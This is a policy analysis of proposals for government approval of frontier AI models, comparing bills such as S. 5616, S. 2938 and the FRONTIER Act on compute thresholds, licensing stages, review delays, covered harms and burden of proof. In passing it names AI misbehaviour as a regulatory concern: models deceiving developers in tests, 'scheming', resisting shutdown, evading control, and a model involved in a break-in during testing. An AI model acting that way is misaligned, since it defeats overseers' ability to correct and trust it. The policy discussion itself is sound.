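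There is a reasonable case for giving the government no such power. An administration that stretched an export law this far might stretch an emergency law too, and a statute would remove the legal doubt that now gives Commerce some reason for caution. But the lack of such a statute didn't stop the government in June. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that without broader safety rules, Commerce may have no option except more private, one-off directives. Unless the courts rule that export law doesn't cover AI models, people who want the government to have no power over releases would need a new law too, exempting the models from export controls.

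## Which AI systems would need approval?

Three of the main bills introduced in Congress since 2024 cover a model only if its developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it. Other proposals use company size as a criterion, either alongside the compute test or instead of it. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) sets the compute threshold at 10^25 operations but exempts developers without large AI revenue or research spending. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) would drop the compute test and regulate any developer that spends enough on AI.

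| Proposal | Training compute | Kind of model | Size of developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 (2024) | Over 10^26 operations | General-purpose, or designed for biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber work; accessible to US users | No test |
| S. 2938 (2025) | Over 10^26 | Any AI system | No test |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Over 10^26, counting later modifications | General-purpose | No test for the basic duties; two higher tiers based on revenue and spending |
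| AI Kill Switch Act (2026) | Over $100 million of computing at US cloud prices | Offered to others | At least $500 million earned from the system in the previous year |
| Anthropic's framework (2026) | Over 10^25 | Any AI model | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year in AI research spending |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule (2025) | No test | No test, but only spending on broadly capable AI counts | Over $1 billion of AI research spending last year, or planned for this year |

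Of these, only S. 5616 comes close to requiring approval before every covered release. The others set thresholds for who must test, disclose or keep an off switch. An approval scheme would also need a threshold, and its placement would matter more, because a developer just above it would have to wait for permission to launch while one just below would not.

### The 10^26 threshold

S. 5616, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, adds two conditions to the compute test. The model must be general-purpose or designed to produce outputs about biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities. It must also be accessible to users in the United States. This second condition is awkward because the bill creates reviews before deployment, when a model may have no users yet. A court would probably read it to include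 models that the developer plans to offer, because otherwise the reviews would cover almost nothing.

The bill also defines a "covered data center" as one that can perform 10^20 operations per second. (This figure really is a speed. Running flat out, such a center would need about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations, and in practice it would need longer.)

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a U.S. Senate bill, covers any AI system above the threshold, even one that only forecasts the weather. Its definition of a developer includes anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" such a system. A small company that made major changes to someone else's open-weight model could therefore have the same duties as the company that trained it.

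The FRONTIER Act would not cover the weather model. The bill text posted by Trahan's office covers only models that are trained on a broad data set, designed for general use, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

None of the three definitions exempts open-weight models, though the White House's voluntary framework does. Both Senate bills define deployment to include releasing an open-source model. Under the FRONTIER Act, publishing a model's weights can count as a substantial modification.

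The number is a rough choice. President Biden's 2023 executive order and S.B. 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, both used 10^26. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that no finding in machine learning research suggested that models above this threshold were especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Most of S.B. 1047's supporters said the aim was to cover the generation of models that would follow GPT-4.

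### How quickly does a fixed threshold go out of date?

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4 and that xAI used about 4.6 × 10^26 to train Grok-3. That puts GPT-4 at about a fifth of the bills' threshold and Grok-3 at almost five times the threshold. Hawley and Blumenthal named GPT-4 in 2023 as an example of a model that should need a license, but their 2025 bill would not cover it. Both models are above Anthropic's threshold of 10^25.

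Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate for language models, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take only 10^25 about 2.1 years from now (log 10 / log 3). If the requirement falls sixfold a year, that drop would take about 1.3 years.

A law with a threshold at 10^26 operations would cover a developer that trained a model slightly above the threshold, but miss competitors that trained an equally capable model with less compute a few months later.

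The same arithmetic applies to Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. At the threefold rate, a developer could match it with 10^26 operations after about 1.4 years, or by the middle of 2026. At the sixfold rate, this would take about ten months. These figures assume that efficiency improves at a steady rate and equally for every ability, which is surely too simple. A training method that makes a model much better at mathematics may do little for its knowledge of biology.

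Whether a fixed threshold covers too little or too much depends on what approval is for. If approval is meant to keep a particular dangerous ability from spreading, the threshold covers too little, because developers will in time be able to produce that ability with fewer than 10^26 operations.

A fixed threshold of 10^26 operations will eventually cover too many models if the purpose is to examine only the most advanced ones. Computing gets cheaper and developers spend more on it, so companies well behind the leaders will cross the threshold too. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that this would burden smaller companies and spread a regulator's few experts too thinly. California's legislators tried to address the problem by amending S.B. 1047 to cover only models that also took at least $100 million of computing to train.

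Both errors can happen at once. A regulator could be busy reviewing mediocre models above the threshold while a smaller company releases a better model below it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example of the second problem is OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model trained to reason through a question before answering. It does better on many tasks when it has more time to think, so its performance depends partly on the computing power used to answer each question. OpenAI also released a much smaller version, o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations. They also point out that a developer can run hundreds of small models together on one task, and a law that measures each model separately would miss the combination.

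These are good objections to treating compute as a measure of danger, but supporters of a threshold can reply that they need compute only as a first filter to set aside the great majority of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves accept that the law routinely uses proxies, and that the most powerful models of the next few years will probably exceed any compute threshold a legislature sets now.

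The reply works better against the complaint that a threshold covers too much. A regulator can quickly approve or exempt a harmless model, but it can't do anything about a dangerous one that no one had to report. The European Union's AI Act handles this by making its threshold of 10^25 a presumption. A developer whose model exceeds it can argue that the model doesn't pose the risks the law covers, and the European Commission can designate a model below it that does.

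### Which computing counts?

When legislators first wrote compute thresholds, the standard view was that developers used about 99 percent of a model's training compute in the initial run, which teaches the model to predict text, and the rest to adjust its behavior afterward. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that by 2025 industry observers put the share used for those adjustments at 10 to 20 percent and that many expected it to rise.

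The FRONTIER Act counts the computation used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification by the developer. (Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples. Reinforcement learning is training that rewards the model for successful attempts.) If a developer used 9 × 10^25 operations in the initial run and another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26. The bill would cover that model, although neither stage alone would have crossed the threshold.

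The answer is probably the same under S. 5616, because it refers to the "total quantity" of compute. S. 2938 is less clear. It covers systems "trained using" more than 10^26 operations of computing power, but it defines computing power to include resources for deploying and running models. If the Energy Department counted those resources, a small model could cross the threshold through heavy use. A developer would have a good argument, however, that only training counts.

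The FRONTIER Act does not settle whether a company that fine-tunes another developer's open-weight model must count the compute used in the original training run. If so, a startup could become a "frontier developer" after a few days of cheap training. Otherwise, nobody may be responsible for a version of the model whose safeguards the startup removed. The bill leaves the definition of a substantial change to regulations.

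Ball and Ramakrishnan list harder cases. Developers often train one model on text that another model wrote, and someone has to decide whether the computing used to write that text counts. Training runs can fail and restart from an earlier point, so a developer might have to count the repeated work twice. A model that kept learning from its users would have no clear end to its training. If a covered model invented a much more efficient design, and the developer used it to build a successor with fewer than 10^26 operations, a court might have to decide whether the successor was covered too.

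Every rule in this area needs definitions, and many definitions in tax law are worse. The authors do not claim that their questions are unanswerable, but they expect developers to aim to stay just under the threshold, as companies do with most thresholds, and regulators to respond by auditing training records without making anyone safer. The temptation would be greater under an approval scheme than under a disclosure law, because developers just below the threshold would also avoid the wait for approval.

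### Who may move the threshold?

The two Senate bills leave it to Congress to change the definition of which systems are covered. Under S. 5616, the Commerce secretary would recommend changes at least every two years, based on models' potential to create chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks, but only a new law could change the definition. Under S. 2938, the Energy secretary could write a new definition, but it would take effect only if both chambers passed a joint resolution approving it and the president signed it, or Congress overrode a veto. Congress has not yet passed any of these bills, so it probably can't be relied on for regular updates.

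The FRONTIER Act would let an under secretary of commerce raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The under secretary would review the thresholds at least every two years and consider improvements in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the compute threshold. If the under secretary concluded that dangerous models had become possible below 10^26, the only option would be to ask Congress to act.

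An agency that could only raise the threshold would be able to correct a threshold that covers too much, without being able to gradually extend its authority to companies that Congress meant to leave alone. But the worked example suggests that the threshold is at least as likely to cover too little, because the compute needed for a given capability would fall ninefold in two years at the slower rate and thirty-six-fold at the faster one.

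Trahan's revision could change this. She had released only a summary of it by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Anthropic wants a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year, with advice from industry, academics and civil society. It also wants safeguards against too much agency discretion, but does not say exactly how far the agency could change the criteria by itself.

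Some stricter proposals would give the regulator more discretion over which systems are covered. Gladstone AI's 2024 report would have let the new agency set the threshold for a license, and Sanders and Casar's bill would let an agency adjust its definition of "advanced" AI. In Europe, the Commission can raise or lower the AI Act's compute threshold. This flexibility would keep a rule up to date, but it worries people who distrust an administration. A hostile official could set a threshold just low enough to cover one company's next model, though it would be hard to avoid covering its competitors' models too.

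### Thresholds based on the size of the company

The FRONTIER Act has three tiers, and each includes the duties of those below it. Any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, whatever its size. It would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents, and it could receive an emergency order.

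A "large" frontier developer would also have to publish a risk framework and undergo yearly audits. A developer qualifies as large if it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. The thresholds for a "very large" developer, which would need continuing assessment by an outside organization, are more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. Representative Trahan's office gives the same amounts in its summary.

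These are three-year totals, so a company could enter the middle tier by spending about $333 million a year, and the top tier by spending about $3.3 billion a year. It must also meet the revenue test, so a lab that had spent $20 billion but not yet sold anything would stay in the lowest tier, even if its model was the most capable in the world.

The sponsors seem to have become stricter about small developers while writing the bill. Their June draft included a revenue threshold for "frontier developers", which state laws lacked, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July bill's lowest tier has no revenue threshold.

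A company can meet Anthropic's size test through either revenue or spending, so the test would cover a lab that spends enough but has no sales. But it would exempt some companies that the FRONTIER Act places in its middle tier. A company that spent $400 million and earned $20 million in each of three years would qualify as "large" under the bill but fall well short of both of Anthropic's figures. Anthropic's framework sets a lower threshold for models, but not necessarily for companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes the thresholds as capturing only a small number of developers. The figures in Anthropic's draft bill, which is still private, may differ.

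The AI Kill Switch Act's size test is stranger because it depends on past revenue. According to Broadband Breakfast, an operator must have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. A new system would have earned nothing that year, so unless the Department of Homeland Security treated it as an update to an existing product, the bill might not apply until the system had been on sale for some time. By then, the developer would have had many months to discover its faults.

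Money is easier to measure than capability, and tests based on it exempt most startups. But nearly every proposal in the table would also exempt a company with 50 employees that found a way to build a very dangerous model cheaply.

### The Carnegie proposal

Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, would base coverage only on a developer's size. Their sample rule would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or who plans to in the current one. Because it counts planned spending, it would cover a well-funded newcomer in its first year, unlike the bills that count only past revenue and spending.

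They compare frontier developers to banks. A bank changes its products constantly, and a failure in its procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, so American regulators supervise the whole firm. Drugs change more slowly, and a company's other failures usually can't make a drug more dangerous once it has shipped. An AI developer's failures can increase the danger, for example if it lets thieves take a secret training method or doesn't notice that an employee is sabotaging its safety systems. A rule based only on each model's properties wouldn't address either failure.

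The authors also expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models do. They acknowledge that a developer could split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under $1 billion. But they argue that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that the split would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier. The FRONTIER Act deals with this by counting affiliates.

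Their other, more serious concession is that rules for the biggest spenders would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They argue that the leading developers would still need special attention, because the newest risks would appear there first. For other developers, they write that they "do not have any very good answer", but they suggest making critical infrastructure more resilient, partly with the help of frontier models.

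The paper addresses whom to regulate and leaves open what the rules should require. It mentions options ranging from disclosure to the constant inspections and operating licenses used for nuclear power. Its proposal is therefore compatible with approval regulation, but would lose some of its advantages under a strict version.

Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that developers constantly alter and combine their models, which makes it hard to define a "new" one. An approval regulator needs a definition, because it has to know which model it approved and how much the developer may change before applying again. The definition hardly matters if a company only has to make regular disclosures about all its systems. Licensing the whole company would also avoid the problem, but each model would no longer have to pass its own tests.

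### Why not measure capability directly?

In 2023 Altman asked for licensing or registration above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". In principle this is the best criterion, because it would cover o1-mini if o1-mini were dangerous, leave out the weather model, and never need adjusting for gains in efficiency.

Altman wanted the approval requirement to apply to development as well as release, but nobody can measure the capabilities of a model that does not exist yet. A developer can extrapolate from smaller models, but Anderljung and colleagues gave the sudden appearance of dangerous abilities as a main reason to regulate frontier models. ControlAI's demand that AI not surpass human intelligence in general tasks has the same difficulty. Without a substitute measure such as compute, a developer might learn that it had broken the rule only after building the model.

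Ball and Ramakrishnan add that a model's abilities are hardest to judge during training, when some of the dangers they worry about would first arise. Researchers also disagree about which behaviors are dangerous and how to detect them. A model that deceives its developer in a test may or may not behave the same way outside the laboratory.

They also think that regulating a developer only when it finds a dangerous ability would give it a reason not to look for one. The law could fix this by requiring testing, but it would then need some other way to decide who must test.

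A law could require tests from every developer above a compute or spending threshold, and require permission only for models whose results show certain dangerous abilities. Anthropic's framework suggests adding a capability threshold later if dangerous models become cheaper to train, which would allow a similar approach. The NSA already uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models belong in the White House's voluntary program, so a capability threshold is at least possible for a finished model. Before a training run begins, a regulator would still have to rely on compute, spending or the developer's own forecast.

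## At what point would a developer need permission?

The strictest proposals would require a developer to get permission before training a covered model and again before deploying it. Most bills in Congress would not require permission before training. Some would let the government block a release, but a developer that had met its other duties could release the model if the government did not object.

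### Before training

Anderljung and colleagues argue that governments need to intervene while a developer is building a model as well as when it releases one. One of their options is to license "the deployment and potentially the development of frontier AI". They seem less sure about licensing development, but the risks they describe support it. They warn that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and go undetected, and that models can spread quickly. If the first check came at release, a thief could already have copied the model, or the developer's staff could have been using it for months.

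Nobody can test a model before it exists, so a license to train one has to rest on other things, such as the developer's forecasts, safety plans and data center security. A drug company, by contrast, already has the compound and can study its toxicity before asking to give it to people. A license to train fits the strict definition of approval regulation only as part of a scheme in which tests follow the training.

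ControlAI would require a training license for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Applicants would have to present detailed plans for managing the model's risks, including how to shut it down. Data centers would need a separate license if they could perform more than 10^17 operations per second. At that speed, a center would take about three years to perform 10^25 operations, so the rule would cover many facilities too slow for anyone to use alone for a training run that needs a license. Licensing them makes some sense if a developer might split a run among several sites, but the regulator would have many more licenses to process.

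The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to register before training a frontier model. They could not "develop, deploy, or operate" one without paying a fee and filing a current disclosure statement. The statement covers only the company's owners, offices and contacts, and the bill doesn't make development depend on anyone approving it. Altman offered registration in 2023 as an alternative to licensing.

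S. 5616, the U.S. Senate bill of 2024, would also impose duties during training, though developers would not need permission to start. They would have to follow government standards for cybersecurity and adversarial testing, and report how they did so.

### Salvador's scheme, from planning to release

*Certified Safe* describes the most detailed approval process. Salvador imagines a regulator called the Federal AI Administration and divides each project into phases. At the end of each phase, the developer must wait for the regulator's approval before continuing, even if the regulator doesn't respond.

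In the planning phase, the developer consults the regulator informally and reports how much computation it expects to use. Normally, only projects above 10^26 operations must continue through the approval process, but the regulator could also require this of a slightly smaller project or one with an unusual design.

The developer then applies for a training authorization. A board of independent experts and senior officials reviews five things:

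- the model's design and training data
- the training timetable
- forecasts of the model's abilities
- safety measures
- security at every site that will hold the model

Most unusually, the developer would predict how well the model will perform at set points during training, with a margin of error, and defend those predictions with evidence from earlier models. Salvador expects developers to have good reason to be accurate, since overestimating performance would mean paying for safeguards they don't need, and underestimating it may lead the regulator to pause the training run.

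During training, the regulator inspects the work and the developer tests saved intermediate versions of the model against the forecasts. The board could stop the run if, for example, the model had already matched the best existing models a third of the way through and the developer expected it to improve much more. Meanwhile, the regulator and the developer agree on requirements for release and a plan of tests to show that the model meets them. As in aviation, an unusual design could bring extra requirements, known as "special conditions". The Airbus A380, the largest passenger aircraft, had 32.

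After training, the developer runs the tests, and the regulator checks the results and repeats a sample of the tests. If the model can't meet a requirement, the developer can ask for a more limited release or alter the model, which would mean repeating a large share of the tests. When the regulator is satisfied, it issues a "model deployment card" that sets out how the developer may use and release the model. Any other deployment is illegal. In this scheme, deployment includes internal use, though a model that only trusted employees will use might face fewer requirements.

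After releasing a model, the developer reports incidents and periodically retests it with the regulator. The regulator also carries out inspections and can suspend or revoke the certificate, but the developer doesn't have to renew it regularly.

The decision before training is the weakest part of the scheme because it relies so much on forecasts. If Anderljung and colleagues are right that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, the forecasts will sometimes miss the abilities that matter most. Salvador acknowledges in a footnote that one of the forecasting methods he cites may not detect them. The tests during training are probably more useful than the authorization before it.

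Salvador would also accept a regime that began with approval at release and added the training gate later, once models had become likelier targets for theft. The Hugging Face break-in, which began inside a test of an unreleased model, is a reason not to wait, but also a reason for the regulator to make sure that developers run their tests safely. (Salvador would have developers run risky experiments in protected environments.)

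### Before release

S. 5616 would require anyone seeking to deploy a covered model to test it with a government-designed evaluation, then send the Commerce Department written notice and the results. An under secretary of commerce could then review the model. The review would have to end within 90 days after the under secretary accepts the notice, and the developer would have to be told the outcome within another five days. The under secretary could prohibit deployment after finding that the developer had not done enough to reduce biological, chemical, nuclear, radiological or cyber risks.

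The bill does not make clear whether the developer would have to wait for any of this. It has no express waiting period, and it bans deploying a model only if the under secretary has already prohibited it. Read literally, the bill would allow a developer to send its notice on Monday and release the model on Tuesday. If the model were open-weight, a prohibition on Wednesday would be nearly useless.

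A court might infer a duty to wait, because otherwise a "pre-deployment review" would make little sense. The Commerce secretary could also settle the question by regulation, since the bill lets the secretary set timelines for the evaluation and the notice. But even with a waiting period, the developer could release its model if the period ended without a prohibition. This puts the bill on step 3, just short of step 4. Gottheimer and Lawler's bill would also let a developer release its model after a missed deadline, but it makes clearer that the government's review comes first.

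The other Senate bill, S. 2938, would require developers to take part in the Energy Department's testing program before deploying a system, but it sets no standard that the system must meet in the tests. Developers might have to hand over the model's weights and training data, and they would get a formal report on the risks the department found.

Whether a developer could release its model before testing finished would depend on what it means to "participate in the program". If signing up and answering requests were enough, the developer could release the model at once. If it had to complete the tests first, a slow department could delay the model indefinitely, even without the power to reject it, because the bill sets no deadline for testing. Hawley and Blumenthal probably didn't intend this, since they wrote the program mainly to gather evidence.

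### At any time

Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act could cover a model's development or internal use as well as its deployment, so they could apply earlier than a rule that covers only release. The government might learn of a danger in time to act, because large developers would normally report every three months on catastrophic risks from internal use. Outside assessors of the very largest developers would also have to alert the secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

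The developer would have 10 days after receiving a provisional order to request a hearing, and the secretary would then have 30 days to hold the hearing and decide. A 45-day provisional order followed by a 90-day final order could keep a model off the market for up to 135 days, and the secretary could renew the final order any number of times. The developer could ask the secretary to lift an order and would get an answer within 14 days.

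Each emergency order would lapse if the secretary did nothing, so the government would have to keep acting to maintain it. Under an approval scheme, the government can keep a model off the market by not deciding.

### How the proposals sort

The table sorts the main proposals, with two foreign laws for comparison, roughly from the strictest to the mildest.

| Proposal | When the government's control applies | If the government says nothing | Step |
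|---|---|---|---|
| Salvador (2024) | Before training and before release or internal use | Developer waits | 4 |
| ControlAI | Before training and before new applications | Developer waits, except for automatic approvals | 4, with a ban |
| Sanders–Casar bill (2026) | Before work on advanced AI | Developer waits | 4, with a ban |
| Gladstone AI (2024) | Before training | Developer waits | 4 |
| Center for AI Policy (2024) | Development of the most dangerous systems | Developer waits | 4 |
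| Microsoft (2023) | Checkpoints before release | Developer waits, if the checkpoints require approval | 4 |
| OpenAI (2023) | Development and release | Developer waits, unless it only has to register | 4, or 2 for registration |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework (2023) | Before development | Developer waits | 4 |
| Romney, Reed, Moran and King's letter (2024) | Before release | Developer waits | 4 |
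| Matheny (2023) | Before release | Developer waits | 4 |
| Marcus (2023) | Before wide release, with recalls later | Developer waits | 4 and 3 |
| Bengio, Russell and co-authors (2024) | Before development, if models become dangerous enough | Developer waits | 4, conditionally |
| China's rules (2023) | Before a public service opens | Company generally waits | Works like 4 |
| S. 5616 (2024) | Before release | Release can go ahead | 3, close to 4 |
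| Gottheimer–Lawler bill (2026) | Before release | Release can go ahead after the deadline | 3, close to 4 |
| Senate draft (2026) | Before release | Release can presumably go ahead | 3 |
| Anthropic's draft bill (2026) | When a judge accepts that danger is imminent | Release can go ahead | 3, with 1 and 2 |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Any time, including during development | Release can go ahead, and orders lapse | 3, with 1 and 2 |
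| AI Kill Switch Act (2026) | After certain incidents | System keeps running | 3 |
| Conner (2026) | When the president restricts a model temporarily | Release can go ahead | 3 |
| EU AI Act | Once a model is on the market | Model stays on the market | 3 and 2 |
| S. 2938 (2025) | Before release | Unclear, but no verdict is needed | 2 |
| OpenAI (2026) | Before release | Release can go ahead | 2 |
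| White House framework (2026) | Before release, if the developer volunteers | Release can go ahead | Below 1 |

### Would each update need permission too?

A permission that covered only the tested version of a model would soon be out of date. But if it covered every later version, a developer could get a modest model approved and then make it much more capable.

Salvador's proposal is fairly lenient after release. A developer that wanted to retrain a certified model to fix a security or safety problem would notify the regulator, which would generally let people keep using the model. A sample of the tests would be repeated, depending on the size of the change. Salvador concedes that a change could be harmful, by accident or on purpose. This still seems a sensible compromise for urgent fixes, because users would otherwise be left with a version known to be faulty.

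ControlAI's proposal would grant automatic approval to an application that was "substantially similar" to an existing license and involved no significant gain in capability. This would save developers a lot of waiting, but only if someone could tell whether a gain was significant without rerunning the tests.

S. 5616 has no separate rule for updates. If each update counted as a new deployment, it could start another 90-day review. A company that updated its model every 30 days would have sent three more notices by the time the office had to respond to the first. Regulations would have to exempt minor changes, or the office would spend much of its time reviewing them.

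Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to publish a new report when a substantial modification, such as releasing the weights or letting customers fine-tune the model, called for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. It could publish the report on the day of the change, with no waiting period. Emergency orders would be stricter, because an order against one model would also cover modified versions and any later model trained largely on its outputs, unless the secretary decided otherwise.

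A model can also become more capable without any change to its weights, if someone builds better software around it. Approval at release can't account for this, because the software may not exist yet. Salvador relies on periodic retesting with the newest techniques, and Anderljung and colleagues want developers to repeat their risk assessments when they learn something significant about a model in use.

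### Would the delay cost too much?

S. 5616 sets time limits for each review, so we can estimate how long a developer might wait if regulations required it to wait for an answer. The review could take 90 days and reporting the result another 5, so the first answer could take 95 days. If the answer was no and the developer requested another review the same day, a second answer could bring the total to 190 days. An appeal to the Commerce secretary could add 90 more, for a total of 280 days, or about nine months.

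These are upper limits, and the under secretary could choose not to review a model at all. But the time limit for the first review starts only when the under secretary accepts the notice, and the bill sets no deadline for accepting it.

Even 95 days is a long time in this industry. A 95-day review that began when Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 would still have been running in June, when Mythos 5 was already on the market. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely 13 days after its limited launch, and it considered even that process unsuitable as a long-term default.

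A delay also helps competitors catch up. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, then after a 190-day delay a competitor could match the model with about 44 percent less computation than at the start (1 − 3^(−190/365)). Customers also go without the model's benefits, such as any help it would have given them in finding security flaws in their own software.

If every leading American developer waited about as long, however, none would gain much on the others. The greater worry is foreign competition. S. 5616 covers models accessible to users in the United States, so a Chinese developer would need a review to sell its model there but could release it everywhere else immediately. Salvador classes the effect of regulatory delay on America's lead in AI as a "deep" challenge, meaning that approval regulation can't succeed without significant further work on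 that problem.

His main answer is to run much of the review alongside development. Drug trials take years partly because each phase depends on the results of the last. Training a frontier model takes several months, and the regulator and developer can use that time to agree on requirements and tests. The developer can then submit each result as soon as it's ready. Developers already spend time testing their models before release, so the extra wait might be fairly short.

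This would work well for planning and paperwork, but less well for testing, since many tests need the finished model. It would also require the regulator to be involved from the start. A law like S. 5616 could not save as much time this way, because the formal review starts only after the developer has finished its own evaluation. Salvador's scheme may shorten the wait before release, but it adds a wait before training, when the developer may have expensive chips sitting idle.

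All of these timetables depend on the regulator having enough staff. S. 5616 authorizes $50 million for the new office and lets it hire up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules, which should help it compete for experts. If the office still fell behind, the deadline would protect developers from the delay, but it would also give a developer with a doubtful model a reason to apply when the office was busiest.

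## What would a developer have to show, and who would judge it?

Most of the bills in Congress would not require a developer to show that its model was safe. S. 5616 comes closest to requiring this, since officials would review whether the developer had done enough to stop its model from helping with weapons or hacking. Under the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, the government would have to show an imminent risk of catastrophe. Today's tests are better at revealing a dangerous ability than at ruling one out, which is a problem for any scheme that makes release depend on proof of safety.

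| Proposal | Harms that count | What would stop a release | Who tests or assesses the model | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 (2024) | CBRN and cyber risks above a baseline | A finding that the safeguards are insufficient | The developer, using the government's evaluation | An under secretary of commerce |
| S. 2938 (2025) | A long list, from loss of control to harm to labor markets | Refusing to take part | The Energy Department | Nobody; the results inform Congress |
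| FRONTIER Act (2026) | 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | The developer, plus a private verifier for the largest companies | The Commerce secretary |
| Anthropic's draft (2026) | Slightly more than the same amounts, from fewer causes | Proof of a foreseeable, imminent risk | The developer and registered private evaluators | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
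| Senate draft (2026) | "Catastrophic risks" | A judgment that the model is unsafe | In dispute | Not settled, but with a role for the courts |

### Which harms count?

S. 5616, the 2024 U.S. Senate bill, covers only chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. A new office in the Commerce Department would design an evaluation to measure whether a model raises these risks above a "baseline", meaning what a person could do without access to a covered frontier model. Suppose volunteers could plan three steps of a ten-step laboratory procedure with a search engine, and seven with the model. The model would exceed the baseline. The office would then use a standard scoring guide to judge the developer's safeguards, and could prohibit release only if it found "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security.

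The baseline excludes help from every covered model, not only the one under review, so a developer couldn't defend its model by pointing out that a rival's covered model gives the same help. (Anthropic made roughly that argument when the government held back its models in June 2026.) But the baseline includes help from models below the compute threshold, so it will rise as those models improve. The office may then have to treat a dangerous ability as ordinary because models it never reviews already have it.

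The office could not require tests for any other risk. A model that deceived its developer or resisted being shut down would pass if it gave no extra help with weapons or hacking. An evaluation of hacking ability might well have flagged the model behind the Hugging Face break-in, but it would not have shown whether the model would attack other people's systems unprompted. But the limit keeps the office's job manageable and would make it harder for an administration to use the review to police a chatbot's politics.

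S. 2938, the U.S. Senate bill of 2025, is at the other extreme. The Energy Department would collect data on loss of control, "scheming" (an AI system deceiving the people in charge of it), weaponization by foreign adversaries or terrorists, and threats to critical infrastructure. It would also collect data on significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets. The bill defines loss of control so broadly that it would cover a chatbot that answered in French after its operator told it to use English.

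Such a list suits a program that gathers evidence, but it would be a poor standard for approval. Every model would probably fail some part of it, and nobody could test other parts before release. For example, whether a model harms the labor market depends largely on how employers use it.

The FRONTIER Act sets a minimum size of harm and limits how the harm can come about. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, a model poses a catastrophic risk if it could foreseeably contribute to a single disaster of the required size in one of these ways:

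- by helping someone develop or release a CBRN or cyber weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or acts that would amount to crimes such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- by evading the control of its developer or user

Help with weapons counts only if it is "not otherwise publicly available". A developer could therefore perhaps defend itself by showing that a rival model gives the same help, at least if the rival is open-weight. S. 5616 would not allow that defense. The harm must also come from a single incident. If a model helped unconnected criminals destroy $1 million worth of equipment at each of 1,000 factories, the total damage would reach $1 billion, but no single attack would come close to that amount.

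The bill also uses a balancing test. A private verifier would assess whether a very large developer's safeguards were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier that thought they weren't would have no veto, however. The Commerce secretary could restrict the model only after finding a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, so a model could be a bad bargain for society and still stay on the market. (The wording leaves the secretary some room, since a risk can be present long before the disaster is. A court might well want more than that.)

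Weighing benefits against risks, as drug regulators routinely do, requires an estimate of how likely the harm is. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $5 billion a year but might help someone carry out an attack that kills 100,000 people. If the verifier values each life at $10 million, the attack would cost $1 trillion, so the benefits outweigh the risk as long as the yearly chance of an attack is below 0.5 percent ($5 billion / $1 trillion). Two verifiers who put that chance at 0.1 percent and 1 percent would reach opposite conclusions, and no existing test could establish which estimate was right.

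Anthropic's draft sets its threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. CNA reports that the danger must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls, which leaves out chemical and nuclear weapons. Baker Botts point out that none of the incidents leading developers recently disclosed caused harm on this scale. The government could still act on a risk of such harm, but officials would have to argue from test results and near misses.

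### Who has to prove it?

When the evidence about a model's safety is unclear, the burden of proof determines whether the model can be released. Salvador's scheme would keep it off the market, while a rule requiring the government to show danger would allow its release.

Suppose, for example, that one in twenty frontier models is dangerous, and that a test catches 80 percent of the dangerous ones but also flags 10 percent of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, the test would flag 40 of the 50 dangerous ones and 95 harmless ones. A flagged model would have about a 30 percent chance of being dangerous (40 / 135), and a model that passed would have about a 1.2 percent chance (10 / 865).

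If the government had to show that a model was more likely than not to be dangerous, it could never block one on this test alone, and if the developer had to show that the chance of danger was below 1 percent, it could never release one. The outcome would depend on the burden of proof, whatever the test result. With a much more accurate test, the two rules would lead to the same decision for most models.

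The FRONTIER Act puts the burden on the government, since the Commerce secretary would have to justify an emergency order if the developer asked for a hearing. Anthropic's draft does the same by requiring Commerce to convince a judge.

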